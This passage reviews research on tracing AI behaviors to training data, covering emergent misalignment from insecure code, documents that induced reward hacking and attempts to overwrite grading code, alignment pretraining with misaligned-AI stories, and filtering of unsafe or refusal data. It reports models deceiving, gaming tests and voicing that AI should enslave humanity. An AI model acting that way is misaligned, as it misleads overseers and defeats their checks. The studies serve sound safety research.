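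Jiao and colleagues' results on unsafe chats show why such controls are necessary. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary ones and used influence methods to find them. When they added chats in which the assistant refused harmful requests, the methods often mistook these refusals for unsafe examples, which involve similar requests but demonstrate the opposite behavior. On a scale where 1 is perfect, EK-FAC's average score for Llama 3.2 1B fell from 0.61 to 0.33. The score of Wildguard, which classifies the text itself, stayed almost the same (0.83 before and 0.82 after).

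### When no single set carries the behavior

Sindlinger and colleagues set two requirements for a property. Filters must be able to pick it out, and it must come from particular training examples rather than from interactions among many. They acknowledge that the second requirement is an idealization.

Even removing the descriptions of a behavior from ordinary text would be difficult. The filter for question phrases caught only 62% of the relevant sentences in a hand-checked sample, and a search for every description of AIs resisting shutdown would probably miss a larger share. Some documents, such as the scene with Hal, both describe and demonstrate the behavior. Researchers can avoid these problems by writing the documents themselves.

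The second problem is harder to avoid, because a model that infers a behavior has to combine information. Berglund and colleagues' models made better use of descriptions when they were also trained on demonstrations of other chatbots, and the Latent AI test depends on two kinds of document. Removing either kind should stop the behavior, so each would pass the retraining check. Removing all German text from pretraining would also stop it, though no one would call ordinary German text the source of Pangolin's habit.

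The ranking test would then penalize a method for correct results. If the descriptions are the target set, demonstrations of other chatbots count as misses, even though the model needed them to use the descriptions. A method could score higher by matching the name "Pangolin" and ignoring everything else the model relied on.

Researchers could avoid treating one set as the right answer by removing the descriptions, the demonstrations of other chatbots and the documents about Latent AI in turn, then in pairs, and retraining each time. They could then check whether each group's summed influence predicts the change in Pangolin's German replies. The pairs matter because, as in the two-hop example, the effects of removing two groups do not simply add up. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that reproducing all their experiments would take about 730 GPU-hours. Retraining on every combination would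 take more, but fine-tuning on a few thousand short documents uses much less compute than training a model from scratch.

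## Tracing a trait learned from bad examples

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. The documents behind a misaligned answer share almost no words with it, whereas in the experiments on grammar and facts they usually shared some. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's 2026 summary, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humanity.

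These training sets are useful for studying demonstrations because every document shows an assistant doing something bad, and none states that the assistant is malicious.

As with Hal, whether the code demonstrates the broader trait depends on how one defines the trait. Every example shows an assistant harming a user who asked for help, but none shows an AI wanting to enslave humanity. The request also matters, because the effect did not appear with secure code or with insecure code framed as educational, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes. An influence method that responded mainly to the code would give the educational and harmful versions nearly the same score.

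Researchers still disagree about why the harm spreads. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three kinds of explanation: fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona the model already had, the model learns the intent that the examples imply, or the training process favors a broad change. If the persona explanation is right, the harm comes partly from pretraining. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the pretraining texts that most activate one such persona are quotes from morally questionable characters.

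The effect can also depend on details of the data, such as the length of the responses. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately. An experiment that compared short descriptions with long chats could easily mistake an effect of length for an effect of document type.

### A concept in place of a completion

An ordinary influence query covers the whole reply, including parts unrelated to the trait. In one test, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, but also mentioned identity verification, privacy and free speech law. The most influential groups of training documents for this reply were about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

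Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced the completion with a direction $v$ in the model's activations that represents a trait such as "evil." With the same sign convention as before, the score is

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z_m) = -\,\nabla_\theta\big(v^\top a_\ell(x;\theta^s)\big)^\top(\mathbf{G}+\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^s)$$

Here $a_\ell(x;\theta^s)$ is the model's activation at layer $\ell$ on a test text $x$, and $v^\top a_\ell$ measures how strongly the trait is active there. Only the query's gradient has changed. A positive score now means adding the document would strengthen the trait's activation, so the score no longer estimates a change in the probability of any text.

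A concept query still needs a test text. The researchers took the five replies from the fine-tuned model that an AI judge had rated as showing the trait most strongly, and averaged their gradients. Using only the top-rated reply made little difference.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to grade-school math problems. Half of each dataset was ordinary data. They ranked the examples by influence, removed those at the top or the bottom, and retrained. The judge then scored the new model from 0 to 100 for evil or sycophancy.

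On all four datasets, concept queries found better examples to remove for the evil trait in Qwen than ordinary influence functions did. They also did better overall for sycophancy and for Llama. For the revenge question, the top topics in the document groups changed to slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues note that one of these groups scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top group from ordinary influence functions. That ratio means little, because one score measures a change in activation and the other a change in the model's predictions.

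Training on the most influential 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more evil model than training on everything. For insecure code, FAR.AI's summary of *Concept Influence* gives an evil score of about 10 after training on the selected examples and 1 after training on the full dataset. Part of this increase could come from leaving out the ordinary half of the data. Training on a random sample of the same size from the bad half would show how much the ranking added.

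### Cheaper approximations

Concept queries take about as much compute as ordinary ones, so Kowal and colleagues derived two shortcuts. If we ignore the curvature, the score becomes

$$-\,v^\top J_x J_m^\top\,\nabla_a\mathcal{L}(z_m)$$

where $J_x$ describes how the activations on the test text change with the parameters, $J_m$ does the same for the training document, and $\nabla_a\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the document's loss with respect to its activations. The shortcuts replace the product $J_x J_m^\top$ with the identity matrix. What remains measures how strongly training on the document would push the document's own activations along $v$.

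Projection Difference approximates that push by comparing activations on the training reply with activations on the model's own reply to the same prompt. Vector Filter skips the comparison and computes $v^\top a_\ell$ on the training example. For 1,000 examples, a full concept query took 1,170 seconds, Projection Difference took 142, and Vector Filter took 57.

The shortcuts worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, but Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the math mistakes. The derivation suggests a reason. The product $J_x J_m^\top$ carries an effect from one text to another, and replacing it with the identity matrix assumes that training changes the activations on a question about revenge and on a math problem in exactly the same way.

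Vector Filter, the simplest method, did best on real assistant chats. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of the chats raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 and its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning it on the 5% of chats that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same benchmark score but an evil score of 0.8.

### Some bad advice matters more

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) removed the ordinary half of the data and examined whether some bad examples matter more than others. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad advice about cars, careers or education, then asked it 44 unrelated questions.

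Their query combined good and bad replies to the same questions, with opposite signs. Anything the replies had in common, such as being in English, mostly canceled out, as in Sindlinger and colleagues' contrast score. The table gives results for career advice, with the text classifier Wildguard as a comparison. The researchers repeated each removal with 12 combinations of starting weights and data order.

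| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to Wildguard | About 45% |
| Least harmful according to Wildguard | About 47% |

The difference was larger when the researchers trained on small parts of the data. Training on the most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth, while the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower. The tenths in between mostly followed the predicted order, so the scores were informative well beyond the top of the ranking.

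The low-scoring examples also taught the narrow task less well. After training on the least influential fifth, the model gave bad career advice just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on all the examples. The scores therefore partly measured how well an example teaches bad advice, not only how far the harm spreads.

Paulo and colleagues could not find out what makes an example influential. Neither its length nor the model's loss on it predicted its influence well. They had a judge model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the vulnerability of the user. Wrongness and overconfidence were moderately correlated with influence, but selecting examples by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence.

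The printed examples do look different. One of the ten most influential replies advises someone with a career gap to claim they worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the ten least influential recommends a free beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience, which is unhelpful but not particularly sinister.

Influence also depended on the model. For career and education advice, some pairs of models had negatively correlated scores, while scores from repeated runs of one model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering usually worked best with a model's own scores.

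This variation makes it harder to compare descriptions with demonstrations. If a set of chats scored higher than a set of articles, it could be because the chats were more extreme. Researchers would need to match the two sets for how strongly they express the behavior, and nobody yet knows exactly which features to match.

### Filtering a known source

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) tested several methods on a mixture of 6,000 chats with risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary chats. They used each method to choose 6,000 chats to remove, then retrained the model.

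| Method | Risky chats removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Change in activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known labels | 6,000 | 0% |

The probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, and the LLM judge is a language model that reads each chat. EK-FAC beat random removal by only 1.8 percentage points. With about 800 test answers per model, that is roughly one standard error, so the difference could easily be noise.

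EK-FAC removed more of the risky chats than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment. This fits Paulo and colleagues' finding that some bad examples matter more than others, but here EK-FAC was worse at finding the ones that mattered. When they mixed good and bad advice, filtering with EK-FAC worked slightly better than filtering with Wildguard, even though Wildguard identified the bad advice almost perfectly. Their query contrasted good and bad replies, which may explain some of the disagreement.

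The judge could label the risky chats correctly just by reading them because they openly demonstrated bad advice. Reading works less well when harmful training data looks harmless.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradients could find such data. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples with those of harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In a fine-tuned Mistral model, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time. In Qwen, the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

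The secure and insecure examples closely resemble each other, so format cannot explain the difference. But both models had trained on the insecure examples and not on the secure ones. That alone could change the gradients, even if the code did not cause the harmful answers.

The retraining results are stronger evidence. Tulu 3 is a public fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples. For Qwen 3 1.7B, removing the 20% of examples whose gradients best matched unsafe replies cut the success rate of an automated attack on the model's safeguards from 47.7% to 37%. Removing the 20% that a judge model rated least safe left the rate at 47.3%. Llama and Olmo models showed the same pattern.

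The removed data included simple coding tasks, arithmetic word problems and records of crashed programs. These do not obviously demonstrate unsafe behavior. Reddy and colleagues suggest that very direct answers might teach a model to comply immediately, but they did not test this.

### Taught or drawn out

Rosser and Lee's main experiment studied seven ordinary habits of an assistant, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They started from OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that focuses on math, code, reasoning and instructions, and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples.

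For each behavior, researchers removed the 10% or 25% of examples that a method ranked highest and retrained the model. No method reliably did better than random removal on any behavior except refusal. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid," but removing the highest-ranked 10% did not make the model use such phrases less.

Two further results suggest that many of these habits did not depend on demonstrations in the fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned only on coding problems still developed most of the habits, though it did not refuse more often. When the researchers removed bold formatting from the training data, the retrained model used bold as often as before.

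Rosser and Lee explain this by distinguishing behavior that fine-tuning teaches from behavior it draws out. The model may already have learned from earlier training how an assistant typically talks. Almost any set of chats could then push it into that role and bring out all the habits together. Mid-training included Tulu 3, part of which was also in the fine-tuning set.

To check this, they started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay," which makes it act more like an assistant. They also looked separately at the replies a judge considered usable. Most of the difference between the models disappeared for some behaviors, but a clear gap remained for bold formatting, refusal and validating feelings. In another test, they cut off a fine-tuned model's replies just before a behavior appeared and let the mid-trained model continue. The results suggested that fine-tuning had taught only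 refusal and validating feelings.

This does not fully explain which behaviors filtering can remove. Fine-tuning seems to teach the model to validate feelings, yet filtering failed to remove that behavior. Rosser and Lee also consider another explanation, that many examples may each contribute a little to the behavior. They used a small sample of the fine-tuning data and trained only an add-on to the model, so full fine-tuning might teach more.

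If the persona explanation of emergent misalignment is right, the bad examples bring out a persona the model already had, but removing them still prevents the harm. Filtering works in this case because ordinary chats don't bring out the harmful persona. It fails to remove bold formatting, perhaps because nearly any chat brings out the assistant persona. The success of filtering depends on whether a small, identifiable set of documents triggers the behavior.

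Reddy and colleagues' success with Tulu 3 is consistent with Rosser and Lee's results. Reddy and colleagues measured whether a model refuses harmful requests under attack, and refusal was the only behavior that Rosser and Lee could filter.

An influence search of the fine-tuning data may find only the examples that trigger a behavior, not the descriptions or demonstrations that taught it. The model might have learned to present both sides from mid-training chats that do so, from articles about how assistants talk, or from both. The coding problems that draw out the habit contain no such chats or articles.

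### Rewriting influential examples

Deleting influential examples often has little effect. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether changing them would have more. They studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Their query was the average log-probability of abstaining replies to 300 such questions.

The researchers used EK-FAC to find the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that should most encourage abstention and the 2.5% that should most discourage it. They then deleted each set, doubled its weight, or replaced its answers while keeping its questions, and retrained from the same starting model each time.

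Deleting or doubling had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing the answers with abstentions worked much better. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions.

| Model | Unchanged data | Random examples rewritten | Encouraging examples rewritten | Discouraging examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
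| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The influence ranking was evidently useful, because rewriting random examples had a smaller effect on every model than rewriting the examples it selected. But these results do not show that the original examples caused the behavior. Rewriting creates new demonstrations of abstention, so it measures what the new answers teach. Rewriting an example can teach abstention well because its question is hard to answer, even if its original answer had almost no effect.

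The same approach gave less clear results for safety refusals in OLMo2-7B. On one benchmark, the model handled 84% of harmful requests safely. That share fell to 42% when the most influential examples taught compliance instead, and to 63% when random examples did. On another benchmark, random examples reduced safety almost as much as influential ones. Teaching more refusal also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

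Rewriting could provide the matched comparison that other experiments lack. Researchers could take one set of influential questions and write two answers to each. In one version the assistant would abstain, and in the other it would explain in general terms that a good assistant abstains from such questions. Researchers could then retrain on each version and compare the effects of demonstrating abstention and describing it. Format would interfere little because both versions would be chats with the same questions.

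### Concept queries and descriptions

Kowal and colleagues' training sets contain only chats, so their results don't settle whether a concept query would treat descriptions more fairly than an ordinary query.

There is good reason to think a concept query would find the descriptions. An ordinary query about Pangolin measures German words, which the descriptions lack, but a concept query could measure a direction that represents speaking German. If training on "Pangolin answers in German" strengthened that direction whenever the prompt named Pangolin, the sentence would score well without sharing a word with the reply. The direction can also come from the middle layers, which seem less tied to particular wording.

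The same property could make the two kinds of document harder to tell apart. An article saying that an assistant gives cruel advice, a chat in which it gives that advice, and an article condemning cruelty are all about cruelty. Vector Filter could give all three a high score because it measures only how strongly a text activates the concept. A full concept query is more selective because it estimates how training on each document would change the model's activations on the test text. But, as with a shared steering vector, a description and a demonstration with equal effects would get equal scores.

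Matching documents by concept can return mixed results, as Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) show in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate concepts, to get features linked to emergent misalignment. They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated those features. The top documents included descriptions of villains on fan sites, first-person accounts of abuse, reports of vigilantes and sarcastic opinion posts.

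Fine-tuning on a feature's top 1,000 documents strengthened that feature in 21 of 23 cases, so the ranking found relevant text. But the fine-tuning did not reliably make the models misaligned. In one part of the experiment, the researchers cleaned up the human-written text and paired it with matching user requests. The highest misalignment rate from this data was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When they had GPT-4o-mini write new requests and replies inspired by the same documents, the rate reached 10.4%, with under 10% of answers incoherent. Requests and replies inspired by random documents produced a rate of 4.0% in the same model with the same settings, so the content of the documents also mattered.

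The experiment shows that text can strongly activate a concept, and even strengthen it in training, without producing the behavior. It does not show that only demonstrations by the assistant cause misalignment, because the cleaned-up documents also appeared as the assistant's replies, and the new replies differed from them in both structure and phrasing. Vetter and colleagues say they cannot tell which difference mattered.

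Luo and colleagues found something similar with a direction for unanswerable questions. Examples that should encourage abstention and examples that should discourage it both scored higher on this direction than the average training example. The direction represents the question, so it does not show whether the assistant abstained or made up an answer.

Concept queries look more useful for measuring how much each kind of document contributes than for inferring which kind a document is. If a researcher has already labeled the documents, high scores for both kinds do no harm, and they may finally reflect the influence of descriptions. If the labels are hidden, similar scores for both kinds would remove the pattern that the researcher hoped to use to infer them. Even for measuring, the summed scores would predict only a change in activation. That prediction would have to match the activations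 of retrained models, and the change in activation would have to predict a change in what the models write, but Vetter and colleagues' results show that the latter is far from guaranteed.

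## Training on documents about AI misconduct

Emergent misalignment comes from examples of bad behavior, but descriptions of it can also change how a model behaves. Several teams have added documents about AI systems to a model's training data and measured how the model behaved. Most had the documents written for the experiment, so they know much more about the source of the behavior than Grosse and colleagues did for the role-play answers.

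### Claude described as a reward hacker

Hu, Wright and colleagues ran the clearest test of training on descriptions alone in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents, one describing a world in which Claude always reward hacks when it gets the chance and the other a world in which it never does. Neither set contained demonstrations. Both used words related to reward hacking about equally often, so any difference between the models trained on them should come from what the documents stated rather than from their vocabulary.

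The researchers further trained pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that invited cheating, such as writing a persuasive review of a flawed phone. The prompt included a few example replies, all honest. A classifier labeled whether each new reply was a reward hack and whether the model reasoned about maximizing reward in its private notes. The table shows the results for the largest model in the main series (XL) and for a separate model, Haiku.

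| Measure | Before | After "always reward hacks" | After "never reward hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, XL | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward hacking, Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reward-seeking notes, XL | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reward-seeking notes, Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

On the log-odds scale that Meinke and Evans used, the "always" documents raised reward hacking by about 0.7 nats in XL and 0.6 in Haiku. Meinke and Evans measured a similar effect for refusals, 0.58 nats, even though they used at most 1,600 short descriptions and the "always" set had 150 million tokens. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but in both studies the descriptions conflicted with demonstrations, which Hu and colleagues put in the prompt and Meinke and Evans put in the training data.

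Not every model changed as expected. The second-largest model in the series did not reward hack more after training on the "always" documents, and the researchers don't know why. The smallest did not reward hack less after training on the "never" documents, perhaps because it often failed to stay on task.

The documents also made claims about Claude, such as that it will always reward hack, and about reward, such as that reward hacking is the most efficient way to get it. A model could therefore have adopted the character described, or it could have learned how to get reward and acted on that. Results from the "never" documents suggest that models did some learning about how to get reward. Those documents made XL's notes more reward-seeking, and Hu and colleagues think this is because some of the documents state that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward.

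Højmark and colleagues later avoided this ambiguity in their o3 experiments because their documents never stated how models behave. In early versions of the experiment, the models reliably stated the new belief when asked but often did not use it in tasks. Berglund and colleagues had seen the same gap between recalling a description and acting on it.

### What later training removed

Hu and colleagues then trained the Haiku models further with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of answers. The model trained on the "always" documents was more deceptive than the others and agreed more with users' politics. On coding problems, it tried to overwrite the code that graded its answers 0.09% of the time, compared with 0.02% for a model trained on neither set of documents.

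More realistic training removed most of these effects. The researchers used either supervised training on example chats or reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless replies. Each method reduced attempts to overwrite the tests to about zero and removed almost all of the added deception. Some smaller effects remained. The "always" model still reward hacked slightly more after every kind of training, though some of these differences may be noise.

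The effects were larger and more common after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because supervised training uses chats from an outside source, while reinforcement learning uses the model's own replies. Descriptions can therefore influence which demonstrations the model later learns from during reinforcement learning, as they did when the Pangolin model discovered the bonus for German reviews.

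In another experiment, supervised training left all the models with little reward-seeking reasoning, so the descriptions no longer seemed to matter. The researchers then rewarded the models for cheating as well as for honest solutions. All of them cheated more, but the one trained on the "always" documents showed substantially more reward-seeking reasoning than the others.

### Good and bad AIs in pretraining

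*Alignment Pretraining* tested a much larger intervention. The researchers pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and changed only the text about AI. They started with 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts about AI safety. Each question describes an AI in a situation, such as designing its own successor, and gives an aligned and a misaligned action. For every question, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the misaligned action, and about as many in which it takes the aligned one.

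These documents mix description and demonstration. They include textbook chapters, research papers, science fiction and movie plot summaries. They tell how an AI chose an action and why it rejected the alternative. A story about an AI that deceives its developers contains an instance of deception, even though it is not a chat. The paper mostly says the documents describe or depict AI behavior, but it once calls them "targeted demonstrations."

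The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The researchers wrote no documents for the textbook questions, so these test whether the effect extends to new situations. The last column gives results on the article questions after supervised training on chats and further training on preferred replies, with a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after later training |
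|---|---|---|---|
| Left as found | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% |
| Filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned AIs added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned AIs added at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| Aligned AIs added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| Aligned AIs added at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% |

The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. The 73.5% is therefore much better evidence than the 50.8% that documents about misaligned AIs can make a model choose misaligned actions.

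Adding the documents only at the end of training changed the models' choices more than adding them throughout, even though it used 500 million tokens of them instead of 5.5 billion. An influence score would not reflect this difference, because it would be the same for an early copy of a document and a late one.

Later training reversed one effect. Before it, the model trained throughout on documents about misaligned AIs made more misaligned choices than the unmodified model, but afterwards it made fewer (20.9% against 33.5%). The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for later training to target. If the result is real, deleting those documents would leave a developer with a worse model, even if scores computed before later training correctly showed that the documents encouraged misconduct. The researchers trained each model only once, using about 20,000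 GPU-hours, so it is hard to know how much of the result is due to chance.

The filtered model provides rare evidence about text that people wrote for other reasons. A list of blocked terms removed about 9% of the pretraining data, including general discussion of AI and fiction about sinister machines such as HAL 9000. Misaligned choices fell from 44.7% to 30.9%. This is close to the retraining test that the role-play lists lacked, but the filter removed articles and stories together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. The filter also removed text about well-behaved AIs.

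The researchers tried stories separately, in models trained on filtered data. In one collection, they rewrote public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* to include a loyal AI companion. These stories were much less effective than the documents based on the test questions. This is weak evidence against demonstrations, because the stories were about everyday situations and spent much of their text on plot and scenery, while the other documents closely resembled the test.

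### Replacing demonstrations with descriptions

Baines and colleagues made a more controlled swap with their charter for ship dispatchers. The charter has seven rules, but the fine-tuning demonstrations covered only five. The researchers wanted to know whether models would follow the other two, which appeared only in the earlier charter documents.

GLM-4.5-Air followed the two missing rules 53% of the time after training on the usual documents, which included worked examples, and 19% of the time after training on unrelated text. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The researchers then replaced the documents that demonstrated those two rules with descriptions of equal total length and retrained. Both models gained less from descriptions alone than from the mixture. The researchers report that the gain fell "by a factor of 0.73" for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma, which could mean two things.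 If the factors are the share of the gain that remained, GLM kept about 25 of its 34 points and Gemma about 4 of its 11. If they are the share that was lost, GLM kept about 9 points and Gemma about 7.

The models' training data still included demonstrations of the other five rules. These may have helped the models use the descriptions, as demonstrations of other chatbots did in Berglund and colleagues' experiments.

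A description can also appear in a model's reasoning without affecting what the model does. Baines and colleagues trained a version of Gemma 4 with reinforcement learning on cases where the charter's crew was also the cheapest. In later cases where the charter's crew was not the cheapest, the model often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting phrases it could only have learned from the charter documents, but then chose the cheapest crew. An influence search could correctly trace the quoted phrase to a description that had no effect on the choice.

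*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) found that training on documents worked much better than training on demonstrations. The documents, mostly written in the style of institutional reports, linked compassion for animals with being a helpful, honest and harmless AI. The demonstrations were question-and-answer pairs in which an AI gave a compassionate reply. Llama 3.1 8B scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare after training on 3,000 documents, compared with 40% after training on the pairs.

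However, the model trained on 5.12 million tokens from the documents and only 0.19 million from the pairs, because it learned from every token of the documents but just the replies in the pairs. Cutting the documents to the same token count would leave about 110 of the 3,000. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that they compared two whole training procedures, not just two kinds of text. The advantage also disappeared after the models trained on 5,000 unrelated examples.

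### From personas to web pages

The text these teams added was machine-written. Vetter and colleagues asked whether ordinary human writing could produce emergent misalignment, and which web pages might have taught models the personas behind it. They first had to identify the relevant features in the models' activations.

For each of four open models, they fine-tuned one copy on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security and another on good advice about the same subject. They ran both copies on 44 prompts and calculated how much the average activation of each feature differed:

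$$\Delta_i = Z_i^{\text{mis}} - Z_i^{\text{align}}$$

Here $Z_i^{\text{mis}}$ is the average activation of feature $i$ in the copy trained on harmful advice, and $Z_i^{\text{align}}$ is its average in the other copy. The subtraction removes changes caused by training on the subject itself. The researchers read explanations of the features that had shifted most and, for each model, chose 25 to 39 features that seemed related to misalignment.

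They then added each feature's direction to the activations of a well-behaved copy. About a fifth of the features made it give misaligned answers, while features chosen at random from the same pool almost never did. This is good evidence that the selected features can cause misaligned answers. Adding the strongest selected feature, which activates on attempts to talk a model into an "evil" mode, made Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62% of the time, whereas fine-tuning on harmful advice produced at most 35%.

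The evidence linking the features to web pages is much weaker. The researchers ranked a million pages by how strongly each activated a feature, but a page can strongly activate a feature without having helped form it during training. A villain's monologue written tomorrow could do so, although no existing model has trained on it. The models' pretraining data is also not public, so the researchers searched another collection and don't know whether the models were trained on the pages they found. Showing cause would require pretraining a model without such pages and checking whether the feature still formed, which the researchers did not have the compute to do.

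Fine-tuning on the human-written pages did not reliably cause misalignment. Fine-tuning on machine-written requests and replies based on those pages was more effective, even across models. Gemma 2 gave misaligned answers 10.8% of the time after training on request-reply pairs based on the pages found for Gemma 3.

The difference could come from authorship or format, since the new replies are machine-written and also answer a request. Separating the two would take two more sets, one of human-written replies and one of machine-written articles. The difference could also come from content, because GPT-4o-mini used each page only as a starting point and may have made the material more directly harmful.

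The experiments on reward hacking and pretraining partly fill the gap. Training on machine-written articles changed the models' behavior, so a chat format is not always necessary. But those articles were explicitly about Claude or other AIs, while many of the web pages were about fictional villains, abuse or politics. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant instead of creating a new one. A document that names the assistant could plausibly create that link more easily than a fan page about a villain.

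### Models with known sources

No published study seems to have computed attribution scores on models trained separately on descriptions and on demonstrations of the same behavior. The closest is a second task from Yu and colleagues, who taught a model made-up rules for sorting objects into two queues, Cedar and Birch. A rule might send a suitcase to Birch if it has a red strap and to Cedar otherwise. Each training document lists eight suitcases with their queues and then states the rule, so it contains both demonstrations and a description.

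With the usual loss, the highest-scoring tokens were mostly the names of items. With the log-odds loss, they were mostly the names of queues, and one relevant document rose from 1,499th place out of 1,500 to 12th. But the queue names appear in both the examples and the rule, so these results don't show which part mattered. A program assembled the documents from separate parts, so it could easily produce one set with only the examples and another with only the rule. Researchers could then retrain on each set separately and on both together, and compare the effects with the scores.

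Sheshadri and colleagues made two training sets for each hidden behavior, which would allow a test on something closer to real misconduct. They adapted the document method from Marks and others' 2025 audit of a model with a hidden objective. All of the original models were later trained against confession, which added demonstrations, but others could use the released data to train new models without that step.

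One way to test an attribution method is to teach one model one behavior from documents and another from chats, then swap the sources in a second model. If one model were trained only on documents and the other only on chats, any method would trace a behavior to the right kind of text, because each model's training data would contain only one kind.

| Model | Source of flattery | Source of opposition to AI regulation |
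|---|---|---|
| A | Documents | Chats |
| B | Chats | Documents |

The query would compare a flattering reply with a plain reply to the same request. A method that correctly identifies the source of the flattery should assign most of the influence to documents in model A and to chats in model B. A method that mainly matches format would assign more influence to chats in both models, including model A's chats about regulation. Those chats might also have a real effect if they help the model act on the documents about flattery, so researchers would have to remove each set and retrain to find its total influence.

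With all 14 behaviors, this design would give 28 cases, half learned from documents and half from chats. Researchers could hide the labels and try to infer each case's source from the pattern of scores alone. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

The compute needed is substantial but not prohibitive. Yu and colleagues' EK-FAC run took about 22 hours on one GPU to score 2,500 short documents token by token on a 4-billion-parameter model. At that rate, the 40,000 documents and 6,000 chats for one behavior would take about 400 hours. Sheshadri and colleagues also made versions of their models based on Qwen 3 14B, which would require much less compute than the 70-billion-parameter originals. A random sample of the documents might also be enough to estimate the totals.

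The models from *Alignment Pretraining* would suit a different test, of data attribution, which the paper proposes as future work. The researchers released the models and the added documents, and each article question has its own set of about 2,800 documents on each side. An attribution method could try to find the set written for a given question among the millions written for others. If it returned documents about other situations, it would not necessarily be wrong, because the effect extended to textbook questions that had no documents of their own.
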